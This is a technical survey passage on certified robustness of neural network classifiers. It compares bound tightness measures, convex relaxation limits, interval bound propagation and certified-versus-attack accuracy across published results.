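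The first effect appears in the two-input example at (1.5, 0.2), where the margin is 1.2 and $h_2$ is only 0.2 above zero. For $\epsilon$ above 0.2, the translation is $2\epsilon + 0.2$ for the intervals and $0.2 + \sqrt{4\epsilon^2 - 0.04}$ for BCP. The table compares the actual radii with the radii $\epsilon M/t$ predicted by assuming that the translation grows in proportion to $\epsilon$.

| Bound | $t$ at $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Predicted radius | $t$ at $\epsilon = 0.3$ | Predicted radius | Actual radius |
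|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.283 | 0.424 | 0.849 | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| Intervals, last layer merged | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Ball and box together | 0.273 | 0.439 | 0.766 | 0.470 | 0.510 |
| Exact image | 0.224 | 0.537 | 0.671 | 0.537 | 0.539 |

The ball has a smaller translation than the intervals at $\epsilon = 0.1$, but the intervals certify a larger radius. Comparing translations at a small $\epsilon$ can therefore give the wrong ranking of two bounds by certified radius, even when the network, input and rival are fixed.

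For the same reason, the reductions in $\tau$ that Lee and colleagues report do not convert reliably into increases in certified radii. If every pair's translation were proportional to $\epsilon$ and fell by the average reported percentage, the radii would grow by a factor of 2.24 on MNIST, 1.85 on CIFAR-10 and 1.34 on Tiny ImageNet. Neither condition holds in general for BCP.

A local Lipschitz constant that holds only within a distance $\epsilon$ of the input cannot certify anything beyond that distance, so the certified radius is the smaller of $\epsilon$ and the margin divided by the Lipschitz term. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) therefore tries eight values of $\epsilon$, from 1/2 down to 1/256, and keeps the largest radius. For the first of its 20 test points, the radius rises from 0.0115 at $\epsilon = 1/2$ to 0.0145 at $\epsilon = 1/32$ because the constant gets tighter. At $\epsilon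 = 1/64 \approx 0.0156$, the whole neighbourhood is certified, so the radius equals $\epsilon$ and smaller values of $\epsilon$ only lower it. The mean of the best radii is 0.0122, which is 6.14 times the mean radius from the trivial global bound. A finer sweep could raise this mean, since many of the best radii equal the $\epsilon$ tried.

### Why τ does not determine the radius

Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 10 multiplies every logit, margin and translation by 10. For the ball at (1, 1) and $\epsilon = 0.3$, $\tau$ rises from 0.849 to 8.49 and the margin from 1 to 10. $\tau$ still equals the margin at $\epsilon = 0.354$, so the certified radius stays the same. Predictions don't change either, and radii from any other bound that scales with the logits are also unchanged.

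Training affects this scale for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Scaling up the logits lowers the cross-entropy of the worst-translated logit at inputs where the worst margin is positive, and raises it where the margin is negative. A network that already certifies most of its training inputs can therefore reduce its certified loss by scaling up its last layer, which raises $\tau$ without changing how certifiable the network is.

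Because $\tau$ is an average over pairs of classes, two bounds with the same $\tau$ can also certify different radii. Suppose there are three classes, and class 1 has a margin of 1 over class 2 and 3 over class 3. One bound has a translation of $2\epsilon$ in both directions between classes 1 and 2, and $4\epsilon$ for the other two pairs. Its $\tau$ is $3.33\epsilon$ and its certified radius is 0.5, which is determined by class 2. Another bound, with $1.6\epsilon$ between classes 1 and 2, $4\epsilon$ between 1 and 3, and $4.4\epsilon$ between 2 and 3, has the same $\tau$ but a radius of 0.625.

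The deciding rival affects $\tau$ less as the number of classes grows. With 200 classes there are 39,800 ordered pairs, so halving a deciding translation of average size lowers $\tau$ by about 0.001%. But with proportional growth, the same change doubles the radius, unless another rival becomes the deciding one before the radius has doubled.

Even with two classes, a lower $\tau$ does not always mean a larger radius. At (1.5, 0), BCP has a lower $\tau$ than the intervals, but both certify a radius of 0.5.

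### Dividing the translation by the margin

Comparing each translation with its own margin removes both problems. The following ratio is derived here from the definitions above, not taken from a published source. For a correctly classified input with label $y$, let

$$q(x) = \max_{m \ne y} \frac{t_m(x;y)}{z_y(x) - z_m(x)}.$$

The certificate succeeds exactly when $q$ is below 1. Scaling all the logits by the same factor doesn't change $q$, which depends only on the rival closest to breaking the certificate. If the translations are proportional to $\epsilon$, the certified radius is $\epsilon/q$, the formula behind the predictions in the table above. For a global Lipschitz bound, $q$ is therefore another way of stating the radius. For bounds that depend on $\epsilon$, $\epsilon/q$ estimates the radius better when $\epsilon$ is close to it, and $q$ reaches 1 at the radius if the translations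 grow continuously with $\epsilon$.

Replacing the translation in $q$ with the true translation gives $q^*$. An input with $q^* < 1 \le q$ is robust but uncertified. If both translations are proportional to $\epsilon$, then $q^*/q = R/R^*$, which is the fraction of the distance to the boundary that the method certifies.

Like $\tau$, $q$ does not separate slack from real movement of the logits, so a high value may indicate a sensitive network rather than a loose bound. $q$ is undefined for misclassified inputs and very large for inputs with a margin near zero. A few such inputs can dominate a mean over the test set, so a median is safer.

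### Comparing certified radii with attacks

The exact boundary distance $R^*$ is usually unknown, so papers compare the certified radius $R$ with the smallest radius $r_{\text{att}}$ at which an attack succeeds. The ratio $r_{\text{att}}/R$ is at least $R^*/R$. A weaker attack makes this ratio larger, just as it widens a gap in logits, but unlike that gap, the ratio does not depend on the scale of the last layer.

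Entesari and colleagues obtain an upper limit on the boundary distance without a search. Their attack certificate uses a bound on curvature, the rate at which the gradient of the margin can change. Suppose the margin $M$ has a gradient of length $g$ at the input, and the curvature is at most $\kappa$ under the $\ell_2$ norm. Moving a distance $r$ directly against the gradient leaves a margin of at most $M - gr + \kappa r^2/2$, and no movement of that length can leave less than $M - gr - \kappa r^2/2$. Setting each expression to zero gives

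$$\frac{\sqrt{g^2 + 2\kappa M} - g}{\kappa} \;\le\; R^* \;\le\; \frac{g - \sqrt{g^2 - 2\kappa M}}{\kappa}.$$

For $M = 1$, $g = 2$ and $\kappa = 1$, the boundary distance must be between 0.449 and 0.586. There is no upper limit if $g^2 < 2\kappa M$, because the gradient could reach zero before the margin does.

The ratio also applies to networks that predict a number instead of a class. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, certify a network that predicts the rotation angle of a handwritten digit. They average its predictions over Gaussian noise and find a radius within which this average cannot move by more than 10 degrees. The largest possible shift takes the place of the translation, and the tolerance of 10 degrees takes the place of the margin. In the version without limits on the network's output, the shift at radius $r$ is at most

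$$\Delta(r) = Gr + \sqrt{C - \sigma^2G^2}\,\sqrt{e^{r^2/\sigma^2} - 1 - r^2/\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $G$ the length of the gradient of the averaged prediction, and $C$ the variance of the network's output under the noise. The second term grows faster than $r$, so cutting the whole shift by a share $p$ would extend the radius by a factor of less than $1/(1-p)$.

Zhang and Frank tested 100 digits at $\sigma = 0.5$, using a tighter version that also takes the limited range of angles into account. PGD found no violation within an $\ell_2$ radius of 5.0 for 18 of the digits, and they excluded these from the ratios. For the other 82, the attack radius averaged 3.41 times the certified radius, with a median of 3.48.

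Excluding the 18 digits makes the certificates look tighter, because those digits probably have the largest ratios. The mean certified radius is 0.156 for all 100 digits and 0.146 for the remaining 82, so it is about 0.20 for the excluded ones. Their attack radii are at least 5.0, so including them would raise the mean ratio to at least 7. The median would probably change much less.

Two of the 82 ratios were below 1 (the smallest was 0.39), which means that PGD found a violation inside the certified radius. This cannot happen with a sound deterministic certificate, but the radius here depends on estimates of the variance and gradient from random samples. Zhang and Frank attribute both cases to errors in these estimates.

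### The convex relaxation barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) studied how much of the gap a better relaxation could close. They considered methods that relax each ReLU separately, including those of Wong and Kolter and of Weng and colleagues. The tightest method of this kind uses the triangle relaxation for every ReLU. Salman and colleagues show that the Lagrangian dual of the exact verification problem, which moves the network's equations into the objective with adjustable multipliers, gives the same bound, although it seems stronger. They call this common limit the convex relaxation barrier.

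To measure the limit, they solved a linear program for each of the lower and upper bounds of every hidden neuron, then another for the margin against each rival class. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared this optimal relaxation with Wong and Kolter's fast backward pass and with PGD by searching for the $\ell_\infty$ radius of ten images from each dataset. The table shows some of the mean radii, and its last column gives the median gap between PGD and the optimal relaxation as a ratio.

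| Network and training | Fast method | Optimal relaxation | PGD | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 2.6 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, nine layers of 500 units, ordinary | 0.0126 | 0.0168 | 0.0458 | 2.7 |
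| MNIST, nine layers of 500 units, adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, ordinary | 0.0075 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.0243 | 0.0276 | 0.0379 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 0.0673 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 | 1.8 |

Salman and colleagues summarise the ratios as 1.5 to 5 for MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, below 1.5 for MNIST networks with certified training, and 1.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10. These ranges roughly match the results for the optimal relaxation, although its median ratios on CIFAR-10 run from 1.3 to 2.1. With the fast method, the largest median ratio on MNIST is about 6.5. Certified training consistently reduces the ratio on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. Randomly initialised networks also had large ratios, so training is not the only cause of the looseness.

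The optimal relaxation increases the radius of the nine-layer adversarially trained network by 37%, but PGD's radius is still more than four times as large. For several other networks, the mean radius increases by exactly 5%. The search for the optimal radius had a tolerance of 5% of the fast method's radius, so these small gains are imprecise.

PGD could account for part of the remaining gap, but a second experiment shows that the relaxation itself is often loose. For an adversarially trained MNIST network with two layers of 100 units, an exact solver with a one-hour limit proved that the robust error at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is at most 34.37%. The upper bound is 61.59% with the optimal relaxation and 71.34% with the fast method. The optimal relaxation therefore fails to certify at least 27% of the test inputs even though they are robust.

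With certified training, however, optimising the relaxation can close nearly the whole gap between the fast method's bound and the exact error. For a network of the same size, trained and tested at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the exact error is 59.85%, the optimal relaxation proves an upper bound of 60.17%, and the fast method proves one of 66.85%. Salman and colleagues accept that the barrier need not prevent progress in certified training, because training can produce networks for which a loose method is accurate enough.

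### Relaxing inputs and neurons together

The barrier applies to methods that treat a ReLU as a function of its summed input alone. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) gets past it by relaxing the weighted sum and the ReLU together. Take a neuron $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with both inputs between 0 and 1. Its summed input ranges from −1 to 1, so the triangle relaxation allows $y$ to reach $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. At $x = (1, 0)$ this bound is 0.5, but the true output is 0. The tightest convex relaxation in terms of $x_1$ and $x_2$ requires $y \le x_1$ and $y \le x_2$, which gives the exact value at this point.

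The difference between the two upper limits can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The tighter relaxation may need exponentially many inequalities, but finding one that a given point violates takes only linear time, so an algorithm can add them as needed. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues report that their fast version verifies more images than the best possible method subject to the barrier. It still considers one neuron at a time and assumes that the neuron's inputs vary independently within a box.

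Multi-neuron relaxations also use the dependence between neurons. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that they too have a limit, even if each layer receives the tightest possible convex relaxation of all its neurons at once. In their example, two inputs between −1 and 1 pass through one layer of ReLUs with outputs

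$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5),$$

and later layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. The pair $(u_1, u_2)$ can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint (1, 1). The true minimum of the output is 1. A convex set that contains the two reachable points must also contain the midpoint, where the output is 0. Relaxations of later layers cannot remove this point because they do not link $u$ back to $x$. If the margin were this output minus 0.5, the network would be robust on the entire square, but no layer-by-layer convex relaxation could prove it.

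Mao and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large, and that a relaxation covering any fixed number of consecutive layers has the same limitation. The error is measured in output units, so multiplying the last layer in the example by a large enough number makes the error as large as desired. The theorem therefore does not imply that certified radii are arbitrarily small compared with boundary distances.

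They also show two ways to make multi-neuron relaxations exact. One is to rewrite the network by adding a polynomial number of ReLUs that leave its function unchanged. This does not work in general for the triangle relaxation, which cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers. The other is to split the input region into convex parts and bound each part separately. Splitting can also make single-neuron relaxations exact, but they need more parts.

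### Signed distance classifiers

A network can also be designed so that even a simple Lipschitz certificate is exact. With two classes, only the margin $F = z_1 - z_2$ matters, and it is zero on the decision boundary. If $F$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, it cannot reach zero within a distance of $|F(x)|$ from $x$, so $|F(x)|$ is a certified radius. Brau and colleagues explain that this radius is smaller than the distance to the boundary wherever $F$ changes more slowly than that distance does.

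The margin in the two-input example has an exact Lipschitz constant of $\sqrt5$, so dividing it by $\sqrt5$ gives a function $F$ with Lipschitz constant 1. At (1, 1), $F$ is 0.447, which is the true distance to the boundary. At (1.5, 0), $F$ is also 0.447, but the nearest boundary point, (1, 0), is 0.5 away. Along the line to that point, only $h_1$ changes, and $F$ falls by 0.894 per unit of distance instead of 1.

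A signed distance classifier's score F(x) is the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, and its certified radius equals the boundary distance at every input. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) shows that such a function exists for essentially any two-class decision rule. The closest adversarial point to x is $x - F(x)\nabla F(x)$. At (1.5, 0), this formula gives (1, 0). If the decision rule has the lowest possible error, no classifier with the same error has better certificates.

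Constructing this score directly would require the boundary distances that verification is meant to find, so designers constrain the gradient instead. Brau and colleagues cite a result that if $F$ is smooth and its gradient has length 1 throughout an open region around the boundary, then $F$ equals the signed distance near the boundary. Ordinary ReLU networks can only approximate this around the corners of the boundary. A signed distance classifier also fixes the scale of its margin, so a margin of 0.5 means that the boundary is 0.5 away in input space. For $\epsilon$ up to that distance, the Lipschitz bound and the exact image both give a translation of $\epsilon$.

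## Ratios of exact to interval bounds

The ratio of certified radius to boundary distance does not depend on the scale of the logits, but the boundary distance is usually unknown. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* uses a ratio of widths that is much cheaper to estimate. For one output of a network, it defines the propagation tightness as

$$T = \frac{\text{width of the smallest interval containing the output's true values}}{\text{width of the interval from IBP}}.$$

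Both intervals are for the same input and the same $\ell_\infty$ perturbation set, and a network with several outputs has one ratio per output. A ratio of 1 means that IBP is exact for that output, and a ratio of 0.1 means that the IBP interval is ten times as wide as the exact one. Multiplying the last layer by a constant scales both widths by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. Here $T$ stands for the paper's $\tau$.

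If the output is the margin between two classes, each width is the sum of the pair's two translations, so $T$ is the sum of the two true translations divided by the sum of the two IBP translations. The fraction of the IBP sum that is slack is therefore $1 - T$. In a network with two classes, $T = \tau^*/\tau$.

### The lost cancellation

A linear network with two inputs shows where IBP loses precision. Its hidden units are $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, and its output is $y = h_1 + h_2$. Each input can vary by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction.

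Substituting the hidden units gives $y = 2x_1$, because the two copies of $x_2$ cancel. The true half-width is $2\epsilon$. IBP instead gives each hidden unit a half-width of $2\epsilon$ and adds them, which makes $4\epsilon$, so $T = 0.5$. To reach the end of this interval, $h_1$ would need $x_2$ at its upper limit while $h_2$ needs it at its lower limit. In terms of the weight matrices, the exact calculation multiplies them and then takes absolute values, while IBP takes absolute values first:

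$$\left|\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}\right| = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose $y$ is the margin and the input is $(1, 0)$, where $y = 2$. The boundary distance is 1, but IBP certifies a radius of only 0.5. In a linear network, the exact and IBP intervals have the same midpoint, so $T$ for the deciding margin equals the fraction of the boundary distance that IBP certifies.

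The loss depends on how closely the cancelling paths match in size. With last-layer weights $(1, a)$, the ratio is $\max(1, |a|)/(1 + |a|)$. It is 0.5 at $a = 1$, 0.75 at $a = 3$, and 1 at $a = 0$, where $x_2$ reaches the output by a single path.

### Global and local versions

The same calculation works for a linear network of any depth. With weight matrices $W^{(1)}, \dots, W^{(L)}$ and a vector $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ of input half-widths, the output half-widths are

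$$\bigl|W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)}\bigr|\,\boldsymbol\epsilon \;\text{ exactly} \qquad \text{and} \qquad |W^{(L)}| \cdots |W^{(1)}|\,\boldsymbol\epsilon \;\text{ with IBP}.$$

Biases shift the midpoints of the intervals but do not change their widths. Neither formula contains the input, so the ratio is the same at every input. If all input coordinates have the same half-width $\epsilon$, the ratio does not depend on $\epsilon$ either.

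For a ReLU network, finding the smallest box around the outputs is as hard as exact verification. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* therefore fixes the activation pattern at the input $x$. Let $D^{(k)}$ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit in layer $k$ and a 0 for each inactive one. The local ratio for output $i$ is

$$T_i(x) = \frac{\bigl[\,\bigl|W^{(L)} D^{(L-1)} W^{(L-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)}\bigr|\,\mathbf 1\,\bigr]_i}{\bigl[\,|W^{(L)}|\, D^{(L-1)} |W^{(L-1)}| \cdots D^{(1)} |W^{(1)}|\,\mathbf 1\,\bigr]_i},$$

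where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. This is the ratio of the rates at which the two boxes grow as $\epsilon$ leaves zero. It is exact as long as no unit can switch, and an approximation at larger $\epsilon$.

The local ratio can be a poor approximation of the actual ratio. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has one active unit at $x = 0.1$, so its local ratio there is 1. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the true outputs run from 0 to 0.6 but the IBP bounds run from 0 to 1.0, so the actual ratio is 0.6.

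Such errors were small in the networks tested. The paper compares local ratios with exact ones from a mixed-integer solver on a three-layer convolutional network. On MNIST, after training at $\epsilon = 0.05$, the mean relative error was at most 0.5% up to the training radius and 2.2% at twice that radius. On CIFAR-10, it was below 0.3% for a network trained on PGD attacks. For a network trained with IBP, the local version overestimated the ratio by about 1.2%. The CIFAR-10 check covers the smaller of the two radii common in experiments on that dataset, 2/255, but not the larger, 8/255. The paper says the check extends beyond 8/255 because it includes 0.01, but 8/255 is about 0.031.

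### When interval bounds are exact

A linear network is propagation invariant if IBP gives the smallest possible box for every input box. With two layers, this happens exactly when, for each pair of an input and an output, all paths between them have the same sign. The sign of a path is the sign of the product of its two weights, and paths with a zero weight don't count. Non-negative weights are sufficient but not necessary. The example above fails because $x_2$ reaches the output with a weight of $+1$ through $h_1$ and $-1$ through $h_2$.

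This condition limits what the network can compute. Suppose that none of the weights connecting two inputs and two outputs to the hidden units is zero. Each of the four input–output pairs has one path through a given hidden unit. The product of the four path weights contains each connecting weight twice, so it is positive. In a propagation-invariant network, each path has the same sign as the total effect of its input on its output, so the product of the four total effects must also be positive. No such network can compute the outputs $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, because their four effects have a negative product.

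As a result, the signs in one row and one column of the end-to-end matrix determine all the others. With 10 inputs and 10 outputs, only 19 of the 100 signs are free. This result depends on the assumption about zeros, because a network whose second layer copies the hidden units to the outputs is propagation invariant whatever its first layer contains.

### Width and depth at initialisation

Random weights produce many cancelling paths. For a two-layer linear network with $n$ hidden units and independent Gaussian weights of mean zero, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* derives

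$$T(n) = \frac{\sqrt\pi\;\Gamma\bigl(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\bigr)}{n\,\Gamma\bigl(\tfrac n2\bigr)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, $T(n)$ is the ratio of the expected widths, and the approximation is for large $n$. The true effect of an input is a sum of $n$ terms with random signs, whose typical size grows as $\sqrt n$. IBP adds the absolute values of the same terms, and that sum grows as $n$. With 500 hidden units, the ratio is 0.056.

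In a two-layer ReLU network, each hidden unit is inactive with probability one half, which leaves fewer paths to cancel. This makes the ratio larger than in the linear network by a factor that approaches $\sqrt2 \approx 1.414$ as the width grows. Simulations on MNIST gave factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one.

Depth makes the loss multiply. For $L$ linear layers whose narrowest hidden layer has $n$ units,

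$$T \le T(n)^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor}.$$

With six layers and 100 units, the limit is $0.125^3 \approx 0.002$, so IBP's box is on average at least 500 times too wide. The scale of the random weights cancels out of these formulas, so initialisation schemes that keep IBP's boxes the same size from layer to layer, which are common in certified training, do not tighten the bounds in this sense.

Another theorem explains why a trained network may still need width. Suppose the data lie in a $k$-dimensional subspace of a much larger input space, and a linear network compresses each data point to $k$ numbers and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is perfect, but the network enlarges boxes around the data points. If the subspace has a random orientation, the smallest box around the reconstruction is about $\sqrt{2k/\pi}$ times as wide as the input box, and IBP's box is about $2k/\pi$ times as wide.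 For $k = 100$, these factors are about 8 and 64. A hidden layer as wide as the input avoids the problem because it can pass every coordinate on unchanged.

### The effect of IBP training

Training with IBP penalises wide boxes, and removing cancelling paths is one way to shrink them without changing the network's function much. The theorem that formalises this idea covers only linear networks in which $T$ is the same for every input–output pair, and it assumes that changes in the weights affect the exact widths by a much smaller percentage than the IBP widths. Under these assumptions, a small gradient step that reduces the difference between the IBP loss and the ordinary loss cannot lower $T$. However, IBP training minimises the whole IBP loss, which includes the ordinary loss, and that part could push $T$ either way, so whether $T$ rises in practice is an empirical question.

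In the paper's experiments with a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the local ratio rose with the radius used in IBP training until it reached 0.98. Adversarial training with PGD barely changed the ratio. At training radii up to 0.005, the network trained with IBP had lower certified accuracy than networks with smaller ratios, despite its tighter bounds. From 0.01 upwards, the tighter bounds outweighed the loss in ordinary accuracy.

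The next table compares five training methods on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. COLT uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak penalty. SABR runs an attack to find a bad input and then propagates a small box around it. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

| Training | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Accuracy (%) | $T$ | Certified accuracy (%) |
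|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 2/255 | 81.2 | 0.001 | – |
| COLT | 2/255 | 78.4 | 0.009 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 78.2 | 0.033 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3 | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7 | 0.057 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4 | 0.124 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

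Accuracy falls as $T$ rises at both radii. Certified accuracy does not follow the same pattern. The network with the highest certified accuracy has a ratio of 0.033 at 2/255, while the one with the highest at 8/255 has a ratio of 0.950. A network with a low ratio can do well because the certificates come from verifiers much tighter than IBP. These verifiers also have limits. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training, report that a seven-layer network trained with PGD withstood attacks on 72.4% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255. A complete verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten.

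Changing the size of SABR's small box varies $T$ at a fixed radius. On a seven-layer network at 2/255, shrinking the box lowered $T$ and raised both ordinary and certified accuracy, until $T$ fell below 0.5 with a box 0.4 times the full size. Across several radii, $T$ depended mostly on the size of the box SABR propagated and much less on the radius to be certified.

Widening a network can also lower $T$ while raising certified accuracy. For a fully connected network with six hidden layers, trained with IBP on MNIST at a radius of 0.1, increasing the width from 100 to 400 units per layer lowered $T$ from 0.871 to 0.803 but raised certified accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9%. Widening the seven-layer convolutional network had smaller effects. The paper reports that certified accuracy improved in all settings, but its results include a fall from 34.17% to 33.98% for IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

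Among IBP-trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers, the share of CIFAR-10 training images that IBP certified at 2/255 peaked at seven layers. $T$ fell with depth up to seven layers and then rose, so trained networks do not show the exponential decline with depth seen at initialisation.

### Weights and depth in linear relaxations

Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, studies how weights and depth affect verifiers that enclose each ReLU between two parallel lines. If a unit's input lies between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$, the vertical distance between the lines is $u|\ell|/(u - \ell)$. The relaxation's lower bound on an output falls below the true minimum by at most the sum of these distances, each multiplied by the absolute value of the relaxation's coefficient for that unit. This sum can exceed the actual gap. For the one-input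 toy network at $\epsilon = 0.6$, it is 0.3 for the margin, although the relaxation is exact.

For a single ReLU with incoming weights $w$, no bias and standard Gaussian inputs, Tang also gives a lower limit on the expected gap:

$$\lVert w \rVert_2 \left(\Phi(r) - \tfrac12\right)\left(r - \tfrac1r\right), \qquad r = \epsilon\,\frac{\lVert w \rVert_1}{\lVert w \rVert_2},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratio of norms is 1 if only one weight is non-zero and $\sqrt d$ if all $d$ weights have the same size, so the gap grows with the size of the weights, their density and $\epsilon$. The formula says nothing for $r$ below 1, where it is negative. Evaluating the expectation exactly adds $\lVert w \rVert_2\,\varphi(r)$, where $\varphi$ is the normal density, and the total is positive at every radius.

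The result on depth concerns networks with $d$ units per layer, no biases, and every weight equal to $1/d^p$. Each layer after the first multiplies both the signal and the first layer's gap by $d^{1-p}$. As depth increases, the gap shrinks toward zero if $p > 1$ and grows without limit if $p < 1$, which Tang calls a phase transition. But the range of the true outputs changes by the same factor, so the gap is the same share of that range at every depth. The result therefore describes the scale of the outputs more than the quality of the relaxation.

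IBP is exact in these networks because they have no negative weights. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, IBP gives a minimum of 0 for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, but the lower of the two parallel lines, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, falls to −1. Tang proves that, for this reason, a relaxation started at the first layer can give an arbitrarily worse bound than one started at a later layer from IBP's box. Intersecting the linear bounds with the interval bounds at every layer reduces this risk. α-CROWN can also avoid the loss in this example by choosing a slope of zero for the lower line.

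### Where the ratio and the certificate disagree

Even the smallest possible box around the logits can fail to certify a robust input. This happens in the one-input toy network at $\epsilon = 0.6$, where IBP's intervals for the two logits match the true ranges, so both ratios are 1. The ratios compare widths along the sides of the box, but the decision boundary, where the two logits are equal, runs diagonally to those sides.

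Applying the ratio to margins instead of logits avoids this problem. In the same network, the true margin has a range of 0.6, and IBP with the last layer merged gives a range of 1.8, so $T$ is 1/3. If $T$ is 1 for every margin, the IBP certificate is exact.

A ratio below 1 is less informative even for margins, because a width includes changes that make the prediction safer. Consider two margins at $x = 0$:

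$$M_+ = 1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad M_- = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

$M_+$ and $M_-$ each have a true range of width $\epsilon$ and an IBP range of width $2\epsilon$, so $T$ is 0.5 for both. For $M_+$, all the looseness is at the upper end, and IBP correctly certifies every radius. For $M_-$, all the looseness is at the lower end, and IBP certifies a radius of only 0.5, although the boundary is at a distance of 1.

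A ratio may also be high because the network has few active paths whose contributions could cancel. If only one hidden unit of a two-layer ReLU network is active at an input, each input coordinate has at most one active path to each output, so the local ratio is 1 regardless of the weights. Mao and colleagues find in their benchmark that certified training leads to sparser activations. They also find networks with similar propagation tightness but very different certified accuracy.

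## Summaries over a test set

Propagation tightness, $\tau$ and the certified radius each describe a bound at one input. To compare methods, researchers summarize the results for thousands of inputs in one number. That number depends on the network's accuracy and the choice of $\epsilon$ as well as the tightness of the bound.

### The interval between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

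The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, and the gap between these two is the share of undecided inputs. The table shows Lee and colleagues' 2020 results for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255. All four networks have four convolutional and three fully connected layers. CAP is the convex outer polytope method of Wong and Kolter, and LMT is the Lipschitz-margin training of Tsuzuku and colleagues. The last two columns can be calculated from the others.

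| Training | Accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Width (points) | Width as a share of PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCP | 63.88 | 58.75 | 49.58 | 9.2 | 16% |
| CAP | 60.14 | 55.67 | 50.29 | 5.4 | 10% |
| LMT | 56.49 | 49.83 | 37.20 | 12.6 | 25% |
| IBP | 34.50 | 31.79 | 24.39 | 7.4 | 23% |

These are historical results, and a tighter verifier or a stronger attack could narrow any of the intervals without retraining the network. CAP's network is certainly more robust on this test set than LMT's, because its certified accuracy exceeds LMT's accuracy under attack. The results don't determine whether BCP's or CAP's network has the higher true robust accuracy.

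A network can have a narrow interval and still perform poorly. IBP's interval is narrower than BCP's, but its certified accuracy is half as high. IBP's network misclassifies 65.5% of the images before any perturbation, and those images cannot be undecided. Dividing the width by the accuracy under attack partly corrects for this. Among the images still classified correctly under PGD, 23% lack a certificate with IBP and 16% with BCP. On MNIST, at a radius of 1.58, LMT has the narrowest interval of the three methods tested (13.0 points) and the lowest certified accuracy.

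In the extreme case, a network gives the same answer to every input, so no perturbation can change its answer and the interval has a width of zero. Lee and colleagues report that LMT and IBP training produced such constant networks on Tiny ImageNet, where always choosing one of the 200 classes is right about 0.5% of the time. BCP's network had an interval 6.6 points wide on the same dataset, with a certified accuracy of 20.1%.

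Training can also change the width of the interval, even with the same verification method and architecture. In their supplementary experiments, Lee and colleagues varied the final weight of the worst-case loss in BCP training. On CIFAR-10, the interval was about 10 points wide with a weight of 1, almost 19 with a weight of 0.5, and 39 with a weight of 0.01. Accuracy under attack stayed between 59% and 62%, so nearly all of the widening came from lower certified accuracy. The attack ran for 100 steps, but a stronger one might have found more adversarial examples for the networks with little certified training.

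The width also depends on $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0$, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack both equal ordinary accuracy, so the width is zero. At a very large $\epsilon$, the attack succeeds on every input unless the network is constant, and the width is zero again. Between these extremes, a small width may mean that the bound is tight, or that $\epsilon$ is too small or too large to reveal a loose bound.

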